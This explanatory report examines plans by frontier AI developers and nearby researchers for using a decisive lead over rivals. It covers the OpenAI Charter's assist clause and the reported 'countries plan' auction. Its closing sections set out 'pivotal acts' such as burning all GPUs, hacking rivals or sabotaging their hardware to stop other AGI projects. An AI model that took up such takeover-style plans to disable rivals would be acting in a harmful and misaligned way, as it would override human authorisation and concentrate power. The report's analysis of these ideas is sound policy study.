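# What frontier AI leaders have said they would do with a decisive lead over rival developers

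## What a decisive lead is and what counts as coercion

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2018, the heads of such companies and researchers close to them have published plans for when one developer, or one group of countries, is far ahead of the rest. In some plans the front-runner helps its rivals, in others it offers them something in exchange for restraint, and in at least one, states threaten to damage each other's projects. The plans mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

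Whether such plans rely on coercion depends on how large a lead they assume and what the front-runner would do to a rival who refused. A lead here means the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. The rival may be a company or a government, at home or abroad. A lead is decisive when its holder can determine what rivals are able to do, whether or not they agree.

### Decisive strategic advantage

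The usual term for a decisive lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He thought that whether a single AI project could get that far ahead depended mostly on how long it would take to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has begun, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will dominate. He thought either outcome was possible for anything in between.

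Bostrom's historical comparison was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. In theory, he wrote, the United States could have threatened to strike the industry of any country that began a bomb programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. It could also have used its arsenal to bargain for a strong international government with a nuclear monopoly. It did propose international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. The American advantage may never have been decisive, because the early arsenal was small and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army.

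The lead needed to dominate the world also changes over time. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 would not do so today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A state with nuclear missiles can refuse many demands even if its AI is poor, though Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence.

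Most of the plans require less than world domination. A developer might have a decisive lead over its domestic competitors but none over a foreign government, so it matters who the rival is in each case.

### How a small lead might grow

AI research is mostly having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. As AI takes over more of this work, the developer with the best AI does research faster and so builds better AI, which speeds up its research further.

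Suppose that developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and that both progress at the same pace until A's model reaches a level at which it doubles the speed of research. A then moves at double speed for the three months B takes to reach that level, which puts A ahead by six months of progress at the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, A would be ahead by thirty months of such progress. B is still three months behind in calendar time, because it now gets the same speed-up and will cover the same ground in the same time. Whenever the acceleration depends only on a developer's own capability, the capability gap widens while the time gap stays the same. The lead becomes dangerous because a developer can do so much more in those three months. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), writing that when technology moves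 fast enough, a lead that would mean little today could be decisive.

For the calendar lead to grow as well, the front-runner must gain something that its rival cannot get by waiting. It might use its revenue to buy up compute (the chips and running time needed to train and operate models), or keep its best models in-house so that nobody can learn from them. Copying shrinks the lead. Rivals can train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or reuse methods that the leader has shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow so closely, which would mean that copying cuts the lead by about half.

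METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

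That is a real feedback effect, but it is well short of an explosion and does not show Anthropic pulling away. When METR included the models of all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details could show others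 how to go faster, which suggests that Anthropic sees value in its lead.

### How large the leads are now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 more models took the top place, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

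These figures somewhat overstate how often the leading company changed, because Epoch AI counts models rather than companies. For example, OpenAI stayed in the lead for 194 days, even though the leading model changed from its o1-mini to its o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and says a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several leads.

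The top-ranked model has changed since. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is worth about four months, or less if progress has sped up. Whether Fable 5.2 leads also depends on the index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, and on a separate index by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tied at 62 one setting lower.

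Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. Epoch AI found that the best of these models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. That test is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. By December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

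Estimates for China as a whole are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, which it calls short given that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

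All of these numbers are based on models that outsiders can test. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Other developers may be holding back models too. Counting unreleased models could make the gaps wider or narrower.

Still, on the public evidence up to early December 2026, no developer holds a decisive lead. A four-month lead over the next American company brings better products and more customers, but it does not let Anthropic decide what OpenAI or Google may build, let alone what anyone in China may. The closest thing to such power is the American position in chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. But the US government controls chip exports, and no AI developer can do so on its own.

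In 2026, Anthropic argued for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better".

### Threats, offers and brute force

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, drew the distinctions that most writers on coercion between states still use. A state using brute force takes what it wants without needing the other side's agreement, as when an army storms a hill. Coercion works by threatening harm to get the other side to agree. Schelling divided it into deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, which aims to make an adversary act or stop what it is already doing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely,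 but a compellent one usually needs a deadline, or a punishment that begins at once and ends when the adversary gives in. Both kinds of threat must include a promise to withhold or end the punishment if the adversary complies, since an adversary that expects to suffer regardless has no reason to comply.

Suppose a government wants to stop a rival from training a dangerous model. If it bombs the data centre without warning, it is using brute force. If it warns that it will bomb any data centre that trains such a model, it is trying to deter the rival. If training has already begun and the government cuts the data centre's power until the rival abandons the run, it is trying to compel the rival.

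Threats and offers both have the form "if you do this, I will do that", and Schelling's scheme does not settle how they differ. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick compared each proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events for the person who receives it. A threat makes refusal worse than the baseline, while an offer makes acceptance better. A robber who demands your money or your life threatens you, since you would otherwise have kept both. A baker who charges for bread does not, although you may go hungry if you refuse to pay.

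"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day, and who proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the slave's usual day, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick held that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient would prefer should count, so the owner is making a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), used only the moral baseline, so a proposal coerces only if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he has a right to be. The dispute remains unsettled, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Coercion" covers it at length.

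Coercion, then, means getting a rival to stop or change course by threatening to make it worse off than it would otherwise be. Applying this definition depends heavily on deciding how the rival would otherwise fare, which is difficult in cases such as access to chips.

Suppose one country has sold AI chips to another for years. In January it stops, purely to weaken the buyer's AI industry. It makes no demands, and nothing the buyer could do would bring the chips back. The buyer may well call this coercion, but the embargo works as brute force does, by limiting what the buyer can do whatever it decides. In June the seller announces that it will resume shipments on the day the buyer admits inspectors to its data centres. The buyer is losing the same chips as before, but now only for as long as it refuses inspectors, which makes the embargo compellence in Schelling's sense.

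The seller's lawyers would reply that by June the buyer expected no chips, so promising them can only be an offer. This reply is weak because it would let anyone turn a threat into an offer by starting the punishment early. The reply is stronger if the embargo has lasted ten years, or if the seller never supplied the buyer at all. On Wertheimer's view, the answer depends on whether the buyer had any right to the chips in the first place, and the dates hardly matter. A government will deny that right if it thinks of chips as its own strategic property, and accept it if it thinks of them as ordinary goods in open trade. Much of the disagreement over whether a plan for AI is coercive is about rights of this kind.

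### The means and the questions

The plans draw on six kinds of means, which run roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Means | What the front-runner or its allies do | When it is coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Give a rival research, staff or compute without conditions | Never |
| Conditional offer | Promise a benefit, such as access to models, in exchange for restraint | Not while refusal costs the rival only the benefit |
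| Denial of inputs | Keep chips, chipmaking equipment, model weights or know-how from a rival | When they threaten to cut off supply, or cut it off until the rival complies |
| Legal compulsion | Have a state or international body force a developer, under law, to submit to tests, delay or stop | Whenever penalties back the law |
| Sabotage | Damage a rival's project, covertly or overtly, short of war | When they threaten it; without a demand it is brute force |
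| Armed force | Attack a rival's facilities or territory | When they threaten it; without a demand it is brute force |

As the table shows, an action's severity does not determine whether it is coercive. A secret act of sabotage may coerce nobody, while an ordinary licensing law coerces every company under it. Coercion is also not always wrong, since most people accept that a state may threaten a drug company with penalties for selling untested medicines.

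The options also depend on who is acting. A company can assist a rival, make it an offer, or keep its own models and know-how to itself, but only a state can ban exports, pass laws or launch air strikes. But a company can ask a state to use these measures, and a rival may then face coercion even though the company itself has made no threat.

Six questions therefore apply to every plan. Where an author leaves one unanswered, the silence is worth recording, above all on the last.

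1. Who acts: a company, a state or a group of states?
2. Against whom: a domestic or a foreign rival, a company or a government?
3. What triggers the action?
4. By what means does the front-runner act?
5. Who authorises it?
6. What happens if the rival refuses?

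## The OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a safer rival

The oldest of these plans is a paragraph in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI committed to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safe and came close to building AGI first. Assistance is the mildest of the six means. It is hard to tell when the promise applies and whether OpenAI still holds to it.

### The founders' emails

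On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, under Demis Hassabis. According to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top fifty or so people. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn something like start-up pay.

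OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December. According to OpenAI's later account, its founders had concluded by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for compute. They began to argue over who would control a company able to raise that much.

In a 2017 email headed "Honest Thoughts", two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes that line. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, includes another passage, in which they wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis, of Google's DeepMind, might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told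 Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

Some of these messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and others through blog posts that OpenAI published in 2024. The Tech Emails Files lists the "dictatorship" email among the exhibits it labels *Musk v. Altman* (2026). It also lists an email from December 2018, some months after the Charter came out, in which Musk put the chance of OpenAI being relevant at 0% and regretted that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. The emails from 2015 and 2017 predate the Charter and show what the founders feared, but it is an inference that this fear led to the clause.

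### The reported plan to have governments bid

The evidence is weaker for another idea from the same period. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Al-Sibai quotes him in *Puppet Masters* as saying he had heard this "from multiple people", so his account is hearsay about events from before he worked at OpenAI.

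Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave the story more support in The New Yorker in April 2026. By their account, summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, an ethics adviser had proposed an international body to prevent an AI arms race. Brockman was unimpressed, and in 2017 he mused instead about playing world powers against each other, perhaps through an auction. Staff called this the "countries plan". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI replied that nobody took such a plan seriously and that people had at most discussed ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker stands by its version and says it reviewed documents from the time. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) later discussed the plan as a national security concern.

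The accounts of two reporters who say they have seen documents are better evidence than Aschenbrenner's recollection of what colleagues told him, but outsiders cannot check those documents as they can the court exhibits. There is also a named witness, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and now works for its competitor Anthropic. He described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI, which he said "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

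If Clark is right, the plan was coercive, although it looked like only a sale. Suppose the United States declined to bid and China bought the system. Without the auction, neither country would have had it, so the United States would be worse off for refusing than if OpenAI had never approached anyone. On Nozick's test, that makes the proposal a threat. The auction differs from one for a painting, where nobody thinks the losing bidders are coerced, because the winner could use the system against the other bidders.

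Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI ever proposed the idea to a government. The policy it published the following year took the opposite approach.

### The terms of the clause

The clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety", where OpenAI says it worries about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

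OpenAI defines neither "value-aligned" nor "safety-conscious". The first most naturally means that a project shares OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and the second presumably concerns how carefully the project works. OpenAI has promised to help only a project that meets both conditions, and a project could easily meet just one. A government laboratory might test its models with great care but intend to use them to dominate its neighbours, while a well-meaning start-up might hardly test its models at all.

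The rival must also come close to AGI "before we do". OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This suits a race with one clear front-runner, but the leading American developers are now a few months apart at most. If the front-runner has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the developers in second and third place probably do too, or will within months. OpenAI might then have the same chance itself, and the Charter doesn't say what happens in that case or how far behind OpenAI would have to be. Because OpenAI wrote only that the trigger "might be" this one, it could pick a later one without breaking its promise.

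OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", which the rival would have to accept. The rival might not want OpenAI's researchers in its offices, or might suspect that OpenAI was after its secrets. Competition authorities could also object, since two leading companies would be agreeing not to compete. The Charter does not address any of these obstacles.

In the Charter, the judge of whether the conditions hold is simply "we", which in 2018 meant a nonprofit with no shareholders. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and in October 2025 turned it into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign that opposed the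 restructuring, notes that the corporation must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. It is debatable whether leaving the race is such a decision, because it is a safety measure by the Charter's reasoning but would also be the biggest commercial decision the company could make.

The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI makes an honest judgement harder. Not For Private Gain's *November update* put the stake at 26% of the company, or $130 billion, after the restructuring. Much of that might vanish if OpenAI stopped competing, so the body that oversees the promise could lose heavily by keeping it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had listed the clause alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as parts of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The restructuring removed the cap.

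"Assisting" is the word in the clause most open to interpretation. OpenAI could stop training larger models and share its safety research with the rival. It could also lend the rival staff or compute, give it model weights, or merge with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". That is narrower than the Charter, under which OpenAI would assist the project itself. A company that helped only with a rival's safety research could keep selling its own products and retain most of its revenue.

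One might also read the clause as a conditional offer that gives developers who want OpenAI's help a reason to take safety seriously. But the terms are too vague for any rival to know how to earn that help, and a developer about to build AGI may not need much of it.

### If the leader is unsafe

The Charter contains nothing about a rival that is ahead and unsafe. OpenAI does not promise to race harder, alert a government or interfere with the rival's work. Yet its founders had worried about this case from the beginning. They distrusted what Hassabis might do with AGI, and while they did, they could not have considered DeepMind "value-aligned" and so would never have assisted it under the clause.

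The Charter also says that to have any effect on AGI's impact, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would be insufficient. So if a careless developer were ahead, OpenAI would presumably keep racing, although the clause was supposed to prevent such a race. If every developer adopted the same clause and thought its rivals less careful than itself, none would ever step aside. The history of the industry suggests that this is what would happen. OpenAI's founders set it up because they did not want Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after falling out with its leadership.

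The Charter also leaves open what OpenAI would do if it held a decisive lead itself. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", the company commits to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". These promises could be read as restraining only OpenAI's own conduct. But making sure that AGI benefits everyone could also include stopping other people from misusing theirs, which a company far enough ahead might be able to do. The Charter neither proposes nor rules out any means of doing this, including coercion.

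These promises are also in tension with the clause. If the second-place project joins the leader, one organisation ends up with more of the world's talent and compute, and the founders' great fear in 2017 was that one organisation, or one man, would control AGI. The outcome then depends on whether the leader is "value-aligned", which is the clause's vaguest condition.

### The merger talks of November 2023

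OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the clause. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board fired Altman and was in contact with Anthropic about a merger.

Sutskever, then on the board, described the talks in a deposition that became public in 2025. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. The deal could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said the talks collapsed over "practical obstacles", which the Marketing AI Institute takes to mean the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. He testified that other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that one of them, Helen Toner, had suggested the merger. Toner disputed this on social media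 soon after the deposition came out.

According to press reports from the time, OpenAI approached Anthropic first. The Information reported this in the headline *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, and Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board was trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, but that the idea did not get very far. The reports and the deposition agree that the companies discussed a merger and that it came to nothing, but who wanted it remains in dispute.

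The episode is a poor test of the clause, which describes a company in second place helping the one in first. OpenAI had the leading model at the time, GPT-4, and no rival was about to beat it to AGI. Its directors approached a company that was behind, and on Palazzolo's account they were looking for a new chief executive.

The talks are more useful as evidence of what assistance on that scale would involve. The two companies could not overcome the practical obstacles in the few days they had. ABC News recounts that within days Altman was back in his job and the board that had fired him was gone. Directors who wanted to invoke the clause against their chief executive's wishes would have that precedent in mind, and they would be trying to redirect a company that is now far larger.

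### "Our principles" and the standing of the Charter

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to assist a safer rival is not among them. Under "resilience", Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious alignment, safety or societal problems had been "sufficiently solved" before OpenAI went further.

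This commitment is weaker than the Charter's. Altman "expects" such periods where the Charter "commits", and he doesn't say what would trigger them. OpenAI would also return to its own work afterwards, whereas under the Charter's clause it would stop competing. But the new passage is broader in two ways. OpenAI's partners need not be ahead of it or share its values, and OpenAI might hold back while in the lead, not only when another developer is ahead, as in the Charter.

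Altman did not withdraw the clause or mention the Charter in his post, so *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) goes too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months after the post, with the clause intact. A line at the top presented it as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", while Altman introduced his own list as "the principles that guide our work". OpenAI does not explain on either page how the two fit together, even though Altman promised in his post to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

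The best evidence on which text governs is a condition set by Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, whom OpenAI needed not to object to its restructuring. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, one of her conditions is that the new corporation keeps the nonprofit's mission and uses the principles in the Charter to carry it out. Not For Private Gain says the "stop-and-assist commitment" survived along with the rest of the Charter, but that an earlier version of the restructuring would have dropped it by default.

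A commitment to a state's attorney general outweighs a blog post, so the clause very probably still stands. It may have lost some force, though. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, which put the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". To enforce the clause today, an attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had misjudged whether a rival was "value-aligned", or how likely it was to succeed within two years. A court seems very unlikely to find a breach on these terms.

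The two texts also differ on what it means to avoid concentrating power. In 2018 OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI that benefits everyone. In April 2026 Altman hoped to put AI in as many people's hands as possible. Earlier that month he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. Desmarais quotes him as writing that the only solution was to share the technology broadly, "and for no one to have the ring". But people can have access to a system without sharing control of it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman never mentions competing providers as a way of spreading power, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising. A company that sees its mission this way has less reason to make room for a rival than the small nonprofit of 2018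 had.

### Has the trigger been met?

Anyone arguing that OpenAI should already have stepped aside would have to show that AGI is more likely than not within two years, that another project will probably get there first, and that this project (Anthropic is the obvious candidate) is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

OpenAI's leaders have supplied much of the evidence on timing. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described in *Built for broad benefit* the company's internal belief that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, less than two years later. But research is only one kind of work, and "may" does not imply a probability above one half. A person could accept both statements and still doubt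 that AI will outperform people at most economically valuable work by the end of 2028.

It is harder to show that Anthropic will reach AGI first. The lead it took in early November 2026 was about four months at most, and OpenAI released a new model later that month. Scores for released models are also a poor guide to who will build AGI first. If such a small lead were enough to trigger the promise, OpenAI might have to stop competing one month and have grounds to resume the next.

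Pachocki wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI would set the bar too high if it argued from this that no rival qualifies, because a project can be safety-conscious without having solved safety, and one that had solved it would have little need of OpenAI's help. Pachocki was also describing almost exactly what the clause was written to prevent, a race without time for precautions. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development that summer, but this falls short of assisting a rival.

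Nobody can show from public evidence whether OpenAI has kept or broken its promise, because OpenAI can make all these judgements in private. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing its estimate of how close its rivals are to building AGI and explaining which of them, if any, it regards as value-aligned.

In practice, stepping aside may also no longer do much good. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of a third developer. The leader can spend three months on safety before OpenAI catches up, or four if OpenAI drops out, so OpenAI's withdrawal gives it one extra month, the gap between second place and third. OpenAI's researchers and compute might help the leader use that time better or extend its lead. But with Google close behind both companies, the extra time could be very short. Even if every American developer joined the leader, Chinese developers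 would be only six or seven months behind.

The clause made more sense when there were few serious contenders. With many, a pause helps most if everybody takes part, and OpenAI's leaders have moved towards that view. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki do not mention stepping aside. They want an international organisation to help the world coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", similar to the international inspectorate that OpenAI proposed in 2023. If such a body could penalise developers for refusing an order to slow down, that would be legal compulsion, which is much further from the Charter's offer of help than the document's friendly tone suggests. They do not explain what would happen to a company or country that refused.

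## Essays by insiders on what a safe leader should do about unsafe rivals

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that is ahead, but did not say what a careful leader should do about a careless rival that is close behind and won't stop. Laboratory heads rarely discuss this case in public. Most people who do are researchers and funders in or around the laboratories, and much of their debate goes back to an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

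### The pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that whoever first has an aligned AGI, meaning one that does what its developers intend, must use it for a "pivotal act" that keeps everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment but is not a frontier developer. The essay gives his own views.

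He thinks the leader has little time. The chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build AGI. He wrote that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software stopped improving everywhere. A careful developer also cannot settle for an AI too weak to be dangerous, because that "does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later".

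In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the leader has to do something drastic while it has few competitors or none. His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate this, and that it slightly overstates how powerful the act would have to be. He expects any act that would really work to be politically unacceptable to propose. He adds that an AI able to do any of this could also kill everyone if it were misaligned, and that its makers would get no second try. He thought nobody was on course to build one safely, so *AGI Ruin* describes how hard the problem is more than it offers a plan for a laboratory.

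Burning the world's GPUs, as Yudkowsky describes, would be brute force rather than coercion, and its targets would include governments as well as companies. He does not say who would authorise it.

A pivotal act need not harm a rival. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a reference article for alignment researchers, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In one example, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed, giving them almost two centuries to work on alignment in a single week. They might still fail, and even if they succeeded, somebody would have to persuade the other developers to use their solution. Another of the article's examples, preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, comes much closer to shutting rivals down. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*,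 most people picked up the term from context without reading the definition.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*. He was responding to an argument he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, that the first group with safe AGI should forcibly shut down every other AGI project. He listed four ways the group might do this: hacking rivals and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running automated media campaigns to get them shut down legally, or demonstrating a powerful weapon and telling them to stop "or else". Only the last is plainly coercion as this report uses the term.

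Critch's main point was that such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to disable its competitors must hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and as the team grows they will begin to suspect each other. Staff also leave and talk. Once competitors learn of the plan, they have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to make sure they reach AGI first. Everyone then takes more risks. If the laboratory wins, it will be under pressure to use its new power quickly, before anybody can defend against it.

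He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects carried on, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the leading company must therefore stop those projects itself. He argued that long before AGI, the company will probably have developed surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

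Critch wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying computer hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use in emergencies including "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". But he objected to AGI developers being the ones to plan this. He added, with relief, that his conversations with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had given him the impression that they did not hold the pivotal-act view. By his own argument, though, a laboratory that did hold the view would have good reason to hide it.

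The best reply came from a reader who agreed that advocating unilateral action does harm. The reader wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which most institutions don't take the danger seriously, and that telling someone in that world that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if the United Nations doesn't care. On this view, Critch's opponents were more pessimistic than he was about persuading governments, but had made no logical error. Another reader doubted the premise, shared by both sides, that someone would need to shut down unsafe AIs. This reader suggested that a safe AI in the lead might instead protect people from them by producing vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals to strike bargains, but conceded that a leader slowed by its own precautions might lose its lead.

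In June 2022 Critch followed up with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which proposed that many people and institutions could together achieve what others wanted from a single act. One of his examples was an "AI immune system". According to one commenter's paraphrase below the post, Yudkowsky replied that this would also require steps outside acceptable politics. He has a point, because defences that stop every dangerous AI must work on the computers of people who never agreed to them.

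Less than a year later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky himself called on governments to ban large training runs internationally, with no exception for themselves or their armed forces. He wrote that states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke it. This is coercion, but it answers one of Critch's complaints because states would be using the force, not a company.

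### Karnofsky's careful company

Holden Karnofsky wrote the most detailed account of what a careful leader might do. In 2022 he was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He had been on OpenAI's board until 2021 and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, but he did not work at an AI lab and was expressing only his own views. He set out his view in *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (2022) and condensed it in *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022).

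He compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Each runner wants to be in front, but any runner who steps on a mine kills them all. A developer that moves too fast may release an AI that turns on humanity, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful developer may release one instead.

Karnofsky classes developers and governments as cautious or incautious by how seriously they take this danger. He hopes that at every moment the cautious ones will together be able to "contain" the incautious, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe once it is deployed. The second kind of containment doesn't restrict what the rival does, so the word covers both defence and attack.

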